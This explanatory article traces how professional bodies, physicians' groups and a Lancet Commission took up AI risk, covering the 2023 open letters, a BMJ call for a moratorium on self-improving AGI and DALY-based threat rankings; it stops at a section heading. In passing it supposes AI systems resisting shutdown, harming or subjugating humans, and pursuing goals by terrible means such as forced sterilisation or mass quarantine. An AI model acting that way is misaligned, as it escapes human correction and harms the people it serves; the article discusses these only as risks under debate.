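# How professional bodies and their members take up AI risk as a public concern

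## Professional bodies, the AI risks they address and how they take positions

A profession is an occupation whose members apply specialised knowledge to particular cases, usually after long training and an examination, and under a code of ethics. Medicine and law are the standard examples. Engineering, psychology, social work and computing fit the definition less neatly. In most countries, for example, nobody needs a licence to write software. The definition also has a political history. Abbott recounts in *The System of Professions* (1988) that scholars who disliked social work easily found a trait that excluded it.

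Since 2023, members of all these occupations have taken public positions on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some spoke through associations more than a century old, while others wrote letters or formed their own groups. The weight of such a position depends on who endorses it.

### The kinds of professional body

A professional association is a membership body that speaks for an occupation. The American Bar Association (ABA), founded in 1878, had over 400,000 members in 2017, according to the Boston Bar Association's *ABA Annual Meeting Recap*. Membership is voluntary, and lawyers who leave can keep practising.

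A professional regulator has legal power to decide who may practise and to discipline those who do. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors. The British Medical Association (BMA) supported the Medical Act of 1858, which created the GMC, but now campaigns for a new regulator. At the BMA's annual meeting in June 2025, its council chair, Philip Banfield, presented a survey of doctors in which 82 per cent wanted a new regulator and 16 per cent had confidence in the GMC's ability to protect the public, according to the BMA (2025). The BMA was using these figures to argue its own case, but they show that doctors and their regulator can be opponents.

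The British Medical Association (BMA) is a professional association and, since 1971, a registered trade union. It negotiates pay and conditions for all employed doctors in the National Health Service, including those who are not members. A union has its own reasons to care about AI, because software can change workloads and staffing even when it doesn't harm patients.

Learned societies exist to advance a subject, mostly through journals, conferences and prizes. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence is one, and its members need not share an employer, licence or clientele. Professionals also sometimes form a group for a single cause, as American and Soviet doctors did in 1980 when they founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. People join such a group because they already agree with its cause, so it can take positions quickly, but it cannot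 claim to represent colleagues who have not joined.

Real bodies mix these types. Canada's institutes of chartered accountants, for example, both represent their members and decide who may become one.

### Three objects of concern

When a professional body announces that it is "addressing AI risk", it may mean any of three things.

Risk in professional practice is the risk of harm from AI in the profession's own work. For example, a lawyer who files a brief citing a court decision that a chatbot invented exposes both themselves and the client to harm.

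Wider social harm reaches people whether or not they ever deal with a professional. Propaganda that AI systems produce in bulk is an example.

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Such a catastrophe could result from misuse, such as a terrorist group using an AI system to help build a biological weapon, or from an AI system's own actions.

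The distinction is not sharp. A chatbot that poses as a therapist does work that psychologists regard as theirs, but in millions of conversations that no psychologist sees. Still, the distinction explains why professional bodies commonly publish guidance on AI in daily practice for years without mentioning catastrophe.

Professional bodies' rules partly explain which AI risks they address. In 2021 the American Bar Association's policy-making House of Delegates began requiring every resolution to advance at least one of four goals: to serve members, to improve the profession, to eliminate bias and enhance diversity, or to advance the rule of law. Guidance on citations invented by AI easily meets this requirement, but supporters of a resolution on human extinction would have to argue that it advances one of the goals, probably the rule of law, before anyone debated its merits. Some of the groups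 that send delegates also restrict how they vote. The Federal Bar Association's *Policy No. 1-12* (2015) requires its delegate to abstain unless a matter falls within the association's issues agenda or concerns the federal justice system. Regulators have even less freedom to take positions, because a statute defines their powers.

Competence also affects which risks a professional body addresses. Doctors can judge whether a program misreads scans, but their training gives them no special expertise on whether a future system would resist being switched off, and a cautious committee may prefer to leave that question to computer scientists. Members also see AI errors in practice, whereas the case for catastrophic risk rests largely on arguments about systems that do not yet exist. An association's silence on catastrophic risk is therefore poor evidence of what its members believe, since it may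 only mean that nobody found a way to raise the question.

### Routes to a position

Professionals have at least seven ways to take a public position, and they differ in whom they commit.

| Route | Who decides | Whom it commits |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of delegates | Members whom local, specialty or other groups choose | The association, until a later vote; individual members may still disagree |
| Board or expert committee | A few officers or specialists | The association if its rules give the committee that power, otherwise the committee alone |
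| President's statement | One elected leader | The leader, and the association as far as existing policy supports the words |
| Journal article or commission | The authors, subject to editors and reviewers | The authors, even where an association owns the journal |
| Technical standard | A working group, then a ballot | Those who adopt it, or whose contracts or laws require it |
| Open letter | Each signatory | The signatories, in their own names |
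| New organisation | The founders | The organisation and those who join it |

A vote of delegates carries the most authority inside an association, and it takes the most work. The ABA's House has more than 550 delegates from the association's own sections and from state, local and specialty bars, by the count of the ABA Journal. The mix is deliberate: Delaware's delegation in February 2023, which Johnston, in *2023 Midyear Meeting of the ABA House of Delegates*, lists by name, included one delegate for the state's young lawyers and another for the ABA's senior lawyers. A resolution that passes becomes ABA policy, and the association can then argue for it before Congress, courts and agencies, as Washington Lawyer (2021) explains. At the meeting that the magazine describes, the House took up more than 40 resolutions in two days, which cannot have left long for each. (Doctors' associations have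 their own procedures for motions.)

Other material published under an association's name carries less weight than its adopted policy, and associations take care to mark the difference. The American Bar Association attaches a notice to its blog posts saying that the views are the authors' own and that its policy is found in the resolutions of its House of Delegates. Newspapers often miss this distinction, so a headline such as "Lawyers' group warns of AI" may refer to a resolution by hundreds of delegates or an essay by two members.

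An open letter avoids a professional body's procedure for taking a position. Its organisers don't have to win over a hostile committee or accept amendments, and a specialist in a small field can sign beside a Nobel laureate. But unlike a vote, which records the members who voted no, a list of 30,000 signatures doesn't show how many people read the letter and declined to sign.

### Competition over jurisdiction

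One reason a profession might take up AI is competition with other professions over work. Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, argued that professions form a system in which each holds a jurisdiction, the area of work that it claims as its own, and the boundaries are "perpetually in dispute". He argued that earlier studies overlooked this competition by examining professions one at a time and expecting each to pass through the same stages, from training school to association to ethics code.

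A jurisdiction falls vacant when new work appears, or when the profession that held it leaves or loses control of it. Another profession then moves in, but to do so it may have to give up some of its older work, or keep only the supervision of it, which opens a vacancy for someone else. Banfield's 2025 speech to the BMA was part of a dispute of this type. He accused the General Medical Council of an "incessant and unsafe blurring of professional boundaries" in how it regulates physician associates, who do some medical work without being doctors.

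Abbott was writing about human rivals, so applying his theory to AI is an inference. But a company that sells legal or psychological advice from a chatbot enters a profession's jurisdiction much as a rival occupation would. If he is right, associations are likely to speak up soonest where AI competes for members' work, and to argue about who is entitled to do that work. Where they cannot keep AI out, they are likely to demand that a member supervise it, the partial retreat Abbott describes.

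Catastrophic AI risk looks like a new jurisdiction, an area of work that no profession yet controls. Computer scientists can claim it as a technical fault, physicians as a threat to public health, and lawyers as a gap in regulation. But a review of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, describes the competition between professions as one over "solvable problems". A profession secures an area of work by showing that it can solve the problems it identifies, and no profession has a proven solution to the loss of control over an AI system. Professions' claims to this area may therefore stay weak for some time.

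The theory also gives sceptics an argument. Abbott discusses an earlier scholar, Jeffrey Berlant, who interpreted the structures of the medical profession, including its ethics codes, as serving economic monopoly. One could interpret a psychologists' warning about chatbots the same way. Self-interest does not make a warning false, and the evidence of harm needs to be examined separately. The suspicion is also less plausible for warnings about catastrophic risk, because few practising doctors or lawyers would gain clients if people believed them.

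### How associations make change legitimate

Abbott's theory concerns rivalry between professions and explains less about how members persuade one another. In *Theorizing Change*, Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings (2002) studied how this persuasion took place among chartered accountants in Alberta, Canada, from 1977 to 1997. They read annual reports, committee papers, minutes and advertisements, and interviewed 25 people. In 1977, accounting firms did mainly audit, tax and insolvency work. By 1997, the national and provincial institutes had declared accountants to be business advisers and had endorsed firms where they could work alongside consultants and lawyers.

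The three authors were most interested in a stage they call "theorization", in which advocates of a change have to specify a general failing and then justify their remedy for it. In the first attempt in Alberta, in 1981, a committee of the provincial institute recommended the mixed firm as practical and desirable but described hardly any problem that it would solve. The institute's council was indifferent. The report "sank without a trace", its chairman said later.

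A national committee had more success in 1986, when it told all accountants, in small and large firms, that their profession was changing fundamentally and presented the new services as an addition to a stable core of work. Reports in 1993 and 1996 went further, each in stronger language. Throughout, the institutes spoke of service, objectivity and integrity and said little about profit. The largest firms, not the institutes, had started the change by moving into consulting, and they found that a demand looked less self-serving when an association made it for them. Examinations and training courses hardly changed during this period.

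This suggests that associations will take positions on AI late, after some of their members have acted. It also suggests that a successful motion will name a problem every member can recognise and appeal to a value the profession already holds, such as patient safety. An abstract warning about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, might end up like the 1981 report.

It is uncertain how far the Alberta case applies to AI risk. Membership was compulsory, and hardly anyone opposed the change because small firms lost nothing when large ones took on consulting. Greenwood and colleagues expected the process to be very different where factions conflict. The accountants were also expanding their own market, whereas most people who raise catastrophic AI risk want others to show restraint.

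### The two open letters of 2023

In the spring of 2023, factions clashed over AI because of two open letters that no professional association had voted on. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published one of them, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to check. The letter expressly did not call for "a pause on AI development in general".

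In one paragraph, the letter covers both wider social harms, such as propaganda and job losses, and the catastrophic risk that nonhuman minds might replace humanity. A reader could accept one kind of concern without the other. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed the letter at the time of the first reports, and the institute later counted 31,810 signatures.

No company paused, and Aguirre (2024) concedes in *The Pause Letter*, the institute's own account one year later, that companies had if anything sped up. He points instead to a burst of government activity: President Biden's executive order on AI, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament's passage of the AI Act. These events followed the letter, but that is weak evidence that it caused them, and the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021. The signatories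 wanted action within months, whereas Alberta's accountants took sixteen years to go from a first committee report to full endorsement.

The second text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no demand for a pause, a law or any other measure. The center kept it short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let them see how many others shared it. This approach attracted people whom the pause letter would have committed to a policy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, as did the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

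Members of other professions appear on the list as individuals, including Laurence Tribe, an emeritus professor at Harvard known for his work on constitutional law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions legal scholars and pandemic scientists among the supporters, but not practising lawyers or doctors. It also quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, who compared the moment to the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb.

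Objections came the same day. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) asked why companies kept releasing a technology they said they feared. She quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who argued that talk of monsters distracted the public from data theft, energy use, bias and a polluted supply of information. Bender's objection is about priorities, and one can accept it without deciding whether the risk of extinction is real. Because computing experts disagreed in public, an association of doctors or lawyers that wanted to defer to them had to choose which ones to follow.

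### Five questions for each case

Later campaigns answered these letters, copied them or tried to improve on them. In 2026 even staff of AI companies issued such a letter, on the pace of development. Asking the same five questions about each case makes the cases comparable.

1. Who decided? Delegates, a board, a group of authors and a set of signatories can each speak for very different numbers of people.
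2. Which risk did they address: risk in professional practice, wider social harm or catastrophic AI risk?
3. How did the organisers recruit members? They may have used an association's own channels, a journal's readership, personal contacts or a public sign-up page.
4. Whom did they try to influence? The audience may be colleagues, an employer, a regulator, a legislature or the AI companies.
5. What followed? A new law, a changed rule or a company's decision counts for more when records connect it to the professionals' action than when it merely came afterwards.

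## Physicians who called for a moratorium on self-improving AI in 2023

In May 2023, after the pause letter and three weeks before the *Statement on AI Risk*, five doctors and public health specialists took the argument about catastrophic AI risk to a medical journal. In *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked other health professionals to campaign for safe AI and supported a moratorium on self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can, though experts disagree on the definition.

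### Five authors and a peer-reviewed opinion

Frederik Federspiel, Ruth Mitchell, Asha Asokan, Carlos Umaña and David McCoy wrote the article. They wrote from the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, Costa Rica and Malaysia, according to the Taipei Times (2023). At the time, Mitchell, a neurosurgeon, chaired the board of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), and Umaña was its co-president. McCoy worked at the United Nations University's International Institute for Global Health.

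The article appeared in *BMJ Global Health* on 9 May. A press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, classifies the article as analysis and opinion, records that outside experts reviewed it, and lists no funding. Peer review of an opinion article means that referees found the argument worth publishing, not that they tested its predictions, and the authors had run no experiment for them to check.

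The journal's manuscript number dates from 2022, which suggests that the journal received a first version before the pause letter made a moratorium daily news, and that the paper's support for one was added later.

### Three threats from misuse

Part of the article deals with risk in professional practice. AI can make errors that hurt patients, expose their data or worsen existing inequalities. The article gives the example of an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, so some of them received too little treatment.

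Most of the argument concerns harm outside the clinic. It relies on a standard idea in public health, the social determinants of health, which are conditions such as work, peace and political freedom that affect people's health long before they see a doctor. This idea lets doctors claim that propaganda and weapons are their business, which in Abbott's terms greatly extends their jurisdiction.

The first threat is the control and manipulation of people. AI can sort huge collections of personal data and images, and the paper links this ability to the Kenyan elections of 2013 and 2017, the 2016 American presidential election and the 2017 French one. BMJ Group's release refers to AI's role in the "subversion" of these elections, while the news site Common Dreams mentions only attempts to subvert them. The weaker wording is easier to defend because it is hard to show that targeted messages changed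 a result. The paper also discusses surveillance, citing China's Social Credit System, which combines facial recognition with records of people's money, movements and police contacts, and at least 75 other countries that have been expanding AI surveillance.

The second threat is lethal autonomous weapons, which can find, select and attack human targets without supervision. Manufacturers could fit them to small drones and produce them cheaply, and the physicians warn of killing "at an industrial scale".

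The third is unemployment. The physicians cite estimates that AI will eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs over the coming decade. They have the most medical evidence on this point, since researchers have long associated unemployment with heavier drinking, drug use, excess weight, depression and a higher risk of suicide. But that research comes from societies where most adults work and unemployment carries a stigma. The physicians concede that nobody knows how people would respond to a world where work is "unavailable or unnecessary".

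### Self-improving AGI and what the moratorium covers

The physicians treat AGI separately because it could do harm without anyone misusing it. They note that people are trying to build machines more intelligent and powerful than themselves, and argue that a machine that could improve itself might gain abilities its makers had not planned. It could use these in ways that "harm or subjugate humans", deliberately or not, and a connection to the internet, vehicles, robots and weapons would give it the means.

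This shows that a catastrophe is conceivable, but not how likely it is, and the physicians claim only that the possibility "is real and has to be considered". They justify a ban by invoking the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a potential harm that is grave and perhaps irreversible is no reason to delay protection. Doctors know this reasoning from drug safety. Critics often object that the principle gives no guidance on how much benefit to give up, and delaying useful medical software would also harm patients.

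The paper calls for a prohibition on "certain types and applications" of AI and joins existing calls for "a moratorium on the development of self-improving AGI". It does not call for a halt to all AI research, so a team training a program to detect tumours could have accepted both restrictions and continued its work.

The scope is also much harder to apply than that of the pause letter, because a laboratory could tell whether it was training a system more powerful than GPT-4. No company claimed to have "self-improving AGI" in 2023, so on a narrow reading the moratorium would have stopped no work then under way. On a broad reading, "development" includes all work that aims at AGI, which several of the largest AI companies had announced as their goal. A regulator would have had to choose between these readings before enforcing the moratorium.

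### How the press widened the call

The journal's own publisher was the first to widen the call. BMJ Group's headline announced a call for a halt to AI research and development, and the first sentence of the release described a moratorium "on AI research". Reporters who worked from the release could easily repeat the mistake. Kennedy, in *Artificial Intelligence May Be ‘Threat’ to Human Health, Experts Warn*, reported that the experts wanted research into both AI and AGI to stop until governments could regulate it properly. Common Dreams described a moratorium on "such technology", in a sentence about AI generally. It also set the article beside an objection that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made to the pause letter.

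Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ* correctly reported that the proposed moratorium covered only self-improving AGI. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) was vaguer, reporting that the doctors wanted AI "reined in".

The difference probably mattered to the doctors the authors hoped to recruit. Many of them use AI in their work or help to test it, and a colleague who demands an end to all AI research is asking them to abandon those projects. A moratorium on self-improving AI, which nobody has built yet, would require far less of them.

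The Axios article also shows how quickly reporting on doctors and AI returns to medical practice. Half of the short piece covers biased hospital algorithms, patients' discomfort with AI in their care, and an essay by Marc Siegel, a professor of medicine at New York University. Siegel asked what would stop insurers from replacing him with "a cheaper, more predictable AI robot", a fear about who does doctors' work that has little to do with human extinction.

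### The nuclear physicians as a model

The physicians who called for a moratorium wanted health professionals to sound the alarm about AI as IPPNW had done about nuclear war. In the federation's central argument, doctors describe what a nuclear explosion does to human bodies and hospitals, show that no health service could treat the survivors, and conclude that prevention is the only remedy. Its members still argue this way in Common Dreams' *From Nagasaki, a Prescription for Survival* (2025), writing that "there is no adequate medical or humanitarian response to the use of nuclear weapons".

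The federation's message was persuasive largely because its members were both American and Soviet. Nuclear weapons cause the same burns and radiation sickness in both countries, so a joint warning from their doctors was harder to dismiss as propaganda than a warning from the other side's government. According to *Reducing the risks of nuclear war*, an editorial that members of IPPNW helped to write, the doctors educated policymakers and the public on both sides of the Iron Curtain and so helped to end the Cold War arms race. The Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the federation the 1985 Peace Prize for this educational work. The prize doesn't show how much the doctors contributed to later arms reductions, which also depended on a new Soviet leadership and years of negotiation between governments.

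The doctors also had help from an official body. Abbasi (2025), in *Ending Nuclear Weapons Before They End Us*, recalls that a committee of scientists and health experts studied the health effects of nuclear war for the World Health Organization (WHO) and produced influential reports. WHO published a shorter report in 1993, then did no further work, and its mandate on the subject lapsed in 2020. In 2025 its member states voted to update the Cold War reports by 2029, as AAFP's *Health Professionals Speak Out against the New Nuclear Arms Race* recounts. (AAFP is the American Academy of Family Physicians.)

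IPPNW's greatest legal success came much later, when the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which it launched in 2007, led to a treaty prohibiting these weapons. In the declaration from its Nagasaki congress, IPPNW (2025) counted 99 countries that had signed or joined the treaty. None of the nuclear-armed states had. Anyone who takes the movement as a model for AI can expect the same difficulty, since a moratorium has little effect if the governments and companies with the most advanced systems don't join it.

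### What doctors knew about nuclear weapons and do not know about AI

When IPPNW began its work, doctors had 35 years of evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where they had treated survivors' burns and followed their cancers. They also knew that the bomb had instantly killed 90 per cent of Hiroshima's health professionals, by AAFP's figure. Doctors have no comparable clinical evidence about AGI, so those who warn about it have to rely on arguments from computer scientists, who disagree with one another.

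Medical knowledge also bore directly on the nuclear debate of the 1980s. Everyone agreed that the warheads existed, but some officials believed that a well-prepared country could come through a nuclear war, and doctors could answer them by counting hospital beds and burns units. The dispute over AGI is about whether people would lose control of such a system at all. If they did and it killed everyone, the health effects would be clear without a physician's explanation.

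Doctors who warned about nuclear war in the 1980s also had to extrapolate. They had never seen a war between two large nuclear arsenals, and their evidence came from two bombs that were small by later standards. Critics still object that no one can verify claims that nuclear war would cause human extinction. Uncertainty about the worst outcome did not disqualify those doctors from speaking, and it need not disqualify physicians who warn about AI. Several of the feared ways AI could cause a catastrophe also involve medicine. Physicians and epidemiologists can use evidence from their own fields to estimate how fast an engineered pathogen would spread, or what happens on a ward when an attack disables its records.

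AI is also part of doctors' daily work and serves their interests in a way nuclear weapons never did. Hospitals use it to read scans and draft letters. Physicians who campaigned against nuclear weapons never had to recruit colleagues who were enthusiastic about the technology. Federspiel and colleagues recognized this difference when they urged doctors to speak out "even as parts of our community espouse the benefits of AI".

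### Replies and Armitage's complaint

The article drew wide press coverage in its first week, but neither BMJ Group's release nor the reports by Axios and Common Dreams mention an endorsement by any medical association. No government imposed the moratorium.

Others in global health accepted that AI might threaten humanity but drew a different conclusion. Faerron Guzmán (2024), in *Global health in the age of AI*, argued that because the risks are existential, the global health community must help develop the technology and press for fairness in its use. This advice would have doctors join AI projects, whereas Federspiel and colleagues would have them try to stop some. A commentary on BMJ's blog site raises a separate concern, that talk of human annihilation makes misinformation and threats to privacy look trivial. Its writer asks, with some irony, why anyone would care about algorithmic bias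 when "we face a robot apocalypse". Emily Bender objected to the *Statement on AI Risk* on similar grounds, and the objection is especially strong in medicine because biased software already affects patients.

Two years after the article, Richard Armitage, a general practitioner who also teaches at the University of Nottingham, complained in *Artificial general intelligence* (Armitage, 2025) that health professionals had paid "almost no regard" to the threat of AGI. His own paper inadvertently supports the complaint, because its 22 references omit the 2023 article even though he proposes the same model, IPPNW, and addresses the same readers.

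He made the case at greater length that September. Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, divides the danger into misuse and misalignment. Misuse includes cyberattacks on patient records, false health information that turns people against vaccines, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Misalignment means a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, or pursues the intended goals by terrible means. Armitage gives medical examples: a system told to improve maternal health might sterilise women by force to prevent pregnancies, and one told to control infections might quarantine everybody. These examples are thought experiments, but they make an abstract problem clear to doctors.

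Part of Armitage's argument is now out of date. He classifies the AI of 2025 as "narrow", unable to carry knowledge from one field to another, yet he also reports that language models pass medical examinations, write discharge summaries, advise on antibiotics and help with peer review. If AGI is one end of a gradual scale, doctors have less time to prepare than his sharp division between narrow AI and AGI implies, but they also have real systems to study.

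Armitage wants a coalition of health professionals that would document the effects of AI as rigorously as IPPNW documented those of nuclear weapons. It would study automation and mental health, assess AI-assisted biological threats and translate the work of AI safety researchers for policymakers. He argues that doctors would be useful in this role because they have public trust, experience in explaining risk, and international networks. He concedes that AI risks "are not as immediately visceral as nuclear explosions". The article is one author's proposal, and it leaves open who would found the coalition, pay for it or persuade busy clinicians to join.

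His complaint was already too sweeping in 2025, given the earlier articles, and has become less accurate since. *Superintelligence*, a long review on healthcare and public health, contrasts a future of international coordination with an uncontrolled race between countries and companies. In October 2026 a commission convened by *The Lancet* classed malicious use of AI and nuclear war as threats with "extinction potential", according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. But a few publications do not show what the millions of other doctors and nurses think.

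### Obstacles to recruiting health professionals

The closest measured comparison is with health professionals' views on climate change. Kotcher and colleagues surveyed 4,654 health professionals in several countries for *Views of health professionals on climate change and health* (*The Lancet Planetary Health*, 2021). Most accepted that humans are changing the climate and felt a responsibility to inform the public and policymakers about the harm to health. Many nevertheless reported personal, professional and societal barriers to doing so, most commonly a lack of time. Participants said that training, materials for patients, policy statements and alerts about chances to act would help.

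The survey was about climate change, not AI, and it may over-represent people who already cared about the climate because it reached participants through health organisations. But it shows that agreeing with a cause and feeling a duty to act are not enough to make health professionals campaign for it. If they have little time for a cause that most participants accepted, they will probably have no more time for one whose scientific basis they consider unsettled.

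The participants' wish for policy statements also points to a gap in the 2023 campaign, which gave doctors no association policy to cite as the profession's view. A doctor who cites Federspiel and colleagues has the support of only five people and a journal's referees.

### The nuclear physicians' federation on AI in 2025 and 2026

IPPNW could take up AI through its existing members, congresses and national affiliates, and it did so mainly as part of the nuclear problem. In January 2025 it and two other Nobel-winning organisations held a webinar on AI in nuclear weapons systems. The speakers included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Mitchell, and Connor Leahy, who heads an AI safety company.

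In October 2025, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) held its world congress in Nagasaki, with 352 delegates from more than 35 countries, according to *Insights and Advocacy from the 2025 IPPNW Nagasaki World Congress* (Bimal, 2025). The congress's declaration mentions AI in one clause, which lists its "rapid and unregulated development" and possible use in nuclear command among the things that make cooperation harder, along with wars, military spending and authoritarian government. The same sentence describes nuclear war and the climate crisis as "twin existential threats". Bimal's account, written for IPPNW's British affiliate, Medact, does not mention AI.

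The congress set up a working group on AI and the nuclear threat. IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons and AI* sets out the federation's two current demands: that the nine nuclear-armed states not build AI into the command and control of their weapons, and that nobody treat nuclear power as the answer to AI's energy needs. Others in the health professions support the first demand. *Ending nuclear weapons before they end us*, an editorial by Abbasi printed in the Australian nursing journal ANMJ, asks governments to ensure that AI "can never trigger the launch of nuclear weapons". Neither demand concerns AGI, whether self-improving or not.

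A broader text came out of a meeting at the Vatican's estate in Castel Gandolfo in July 2026. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Czy AI doprowadzi do nowej Hiroszimy?* (2026), James Muller, a retired cardiologist and co-founder of IPPNW, spent two years organising the meeting and talked to representatives of the Vatican, the United States, Russia and the United Nations. His method resembled that of the 1980s, except that it also involved the AI companies. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, counts more than 200 participants, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders, nuclear experts and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

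The participants adopted a declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). One clause, which resembles the moratorium called for in 2023, opposes "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless someone can monitor and halt the process. This is milder than the earlier demand in that a developer who can do both may proceed. But the declaration also goes further, asking governments and companies to enable a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI development in general, with verification and outside evaluations.

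The participants adopted this text in their own capacity, and it is not IPPNW policy. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called it "a useful starting point" whose value depends on whether governments turn its principles into rules. The federation itself remained focused on nuclear weapons. In IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), Mitchell argues that AI is already being integrated into nuclear weapons systems and that this "cannot be reversed", so the weapons themselves must be abolished. This argument is in tension with the federation's demand that states keep AI out of nuclear command. Although Mitchell had co-written the 2023 article, the same account of the meeting omits the clause on self-improvement and the call for a slowdown.

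## The Lancet Commission that ranked AI among threats to health in 2026

On 11 October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented a warning at the World Health Summit in Berlin and published it in *The Lancet*, one of the oldest and most influential medical journals. The commission had 35 members, whereas the 2023 opinion article calling for a moratorium came from five physicians. The members identified 17 threats that they expect to do great harm by 2100, and judged only two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, capable of causing human extinction.

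### Who appoints and pays for a journal commission

A journal commission is a group of experts who study a subject for several years and publish a long report with recommendations. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, names the three people who announced this commission in December 2022: Natalia Kanem, then head of the United Nations Population Fund; Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington; and Richard Horton, editor-in-chief of *The Lancet*. Stanford Medicine credits Murray with helping to start it.

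Many of the commissioners were not doctors. In IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), Murray described them as current and former heads of state, leaders of public health institutions and funding organisations, specialists in particular threats, and youth representatives. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita still presented the report as a warning from the medical community, which shows that a journal's name can make a group of mixed professions seem medical.

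Outside grants often pay for such work. *The Lancet Commission on improving population health post COVID* (2025), a report by a different group, acknowledges three awards from the research charity Wellcome. The University of Bath's catalogue lists the report as peer-reviewed. Reviewers can check a commission's reasoning and its use of data, but not yet whether a forecast for 2100 is accurate. Murray co-chaired the threats commission and also directed the institute that supplied its data and forecasts. This made the modelling easier to organise, but made the commission less likely to question the model.

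No association's members elected the commissioners or voted on their report, so the American Medical Association, for example, can adopt, dispute or ignore the findings. Even *The Lancet* gave its own view in a separate editorial.

The work took much longer than planned. Murray hoped for results at the end of 2024, but CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast page from a Washington think tank, later announced the report for a February meeting of the Munich Security Conference. AI seems to have been added to the list during the work. Murray's 2022 description mentions pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and drug-resistant infections, and Down To Earth's *Lancet Commission will look at factors that will impact population health* adds food insecurity and weakening cooperation between states, but neither mentions AI. By the time of the podcast, the commission had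 to take malicious AI into account as a "wildcard".

### How the commissioners chose 17 threats

The commissioners defined a threat as one of the largest causes of future health loss that policy can reduce, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. This definition is broad enough that their list includes obesity and poor schooling as well as nuclear war.

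The commission examined hundreds of diseases and social and economic conditions and arranged them in a four-level pyramid, according to *A mesterséges intelligenciától a néma gyilkosokig* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The two threats with extinction potential are at the top. Each of the 15 below them accounts for the avoidable loss of at least a billion years of healthy life by 2100, about twice the toll of COVID-19.

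Some very deadly things are missing. The commissioners left out ischaemic heart disease and some cancers because these already receive political attention and money. They left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because either is very unlikely to strike within 75 years. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that they also excluded mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, because nobody has made one and it is too early to quantify the danger. (Portfolio reports that mirror bacteria do appear in the commission's discussion of AI-assisted bioweapons.)

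Excluding mirror life seems inconsistent with the treatment of AI. Like mirror life, superintelligence does not exist, and the commissioners concede that "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude" has occurred. One practical difference is that forecasters had already made numerical estimates of the risk from AI.

### What the billions of lost years measure

The commission's unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which stands for one lost year of healthy life. It has two parts:

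DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × the severity of the condition)

Severity runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. A woman who dies at 50 when she could have expected to reach 80 loses 30 DALYs. If she had also spent ten years with an illness of severity 0.2, that would add two more.

For each threat the commissioners modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one, covering 204 countries and territories from 2025 to 2100. The published figure is the gap between the two. It therefore measures how much good policy could save, and not how much harm the threat will do in total. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives these figures:

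| Threat | Avoidable loss by 2100, in billions of DALYs | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, with poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 | Health data |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 | Health and social data |
| Income inequality | 13.8 | Health and social data |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 | Expert forecasts |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 | Expert forecasts |
| Climate change | 1.89 | Comparison of 1.8°C and 4.4°C of warming |

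Press accounts give the same figure for AI but do not always interpret it the same way. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes it as about the same as the figure for obesity, but the obesity figure is more than twice as large. Readers also cannot add the figures for different threats together, because one person may be obese, poor and badly schooled, and the sum would count some lost years more than once.

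The row for climate change is the most misleading one to compare with AI's, because the commission held climate change to a stricter standard of evidence. The numbers make AI appear over five times as important, but the climate figure includes only direct harms that researchers can measure now, such as extreme heat and air pollution, and omits drought, displacement and mental illness. The commission had to accept weaker evidence for AI, because that figure rests on forecasts of catastrophes that nobody has observed.

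### How an assumed probability becomes 10.4 billion years

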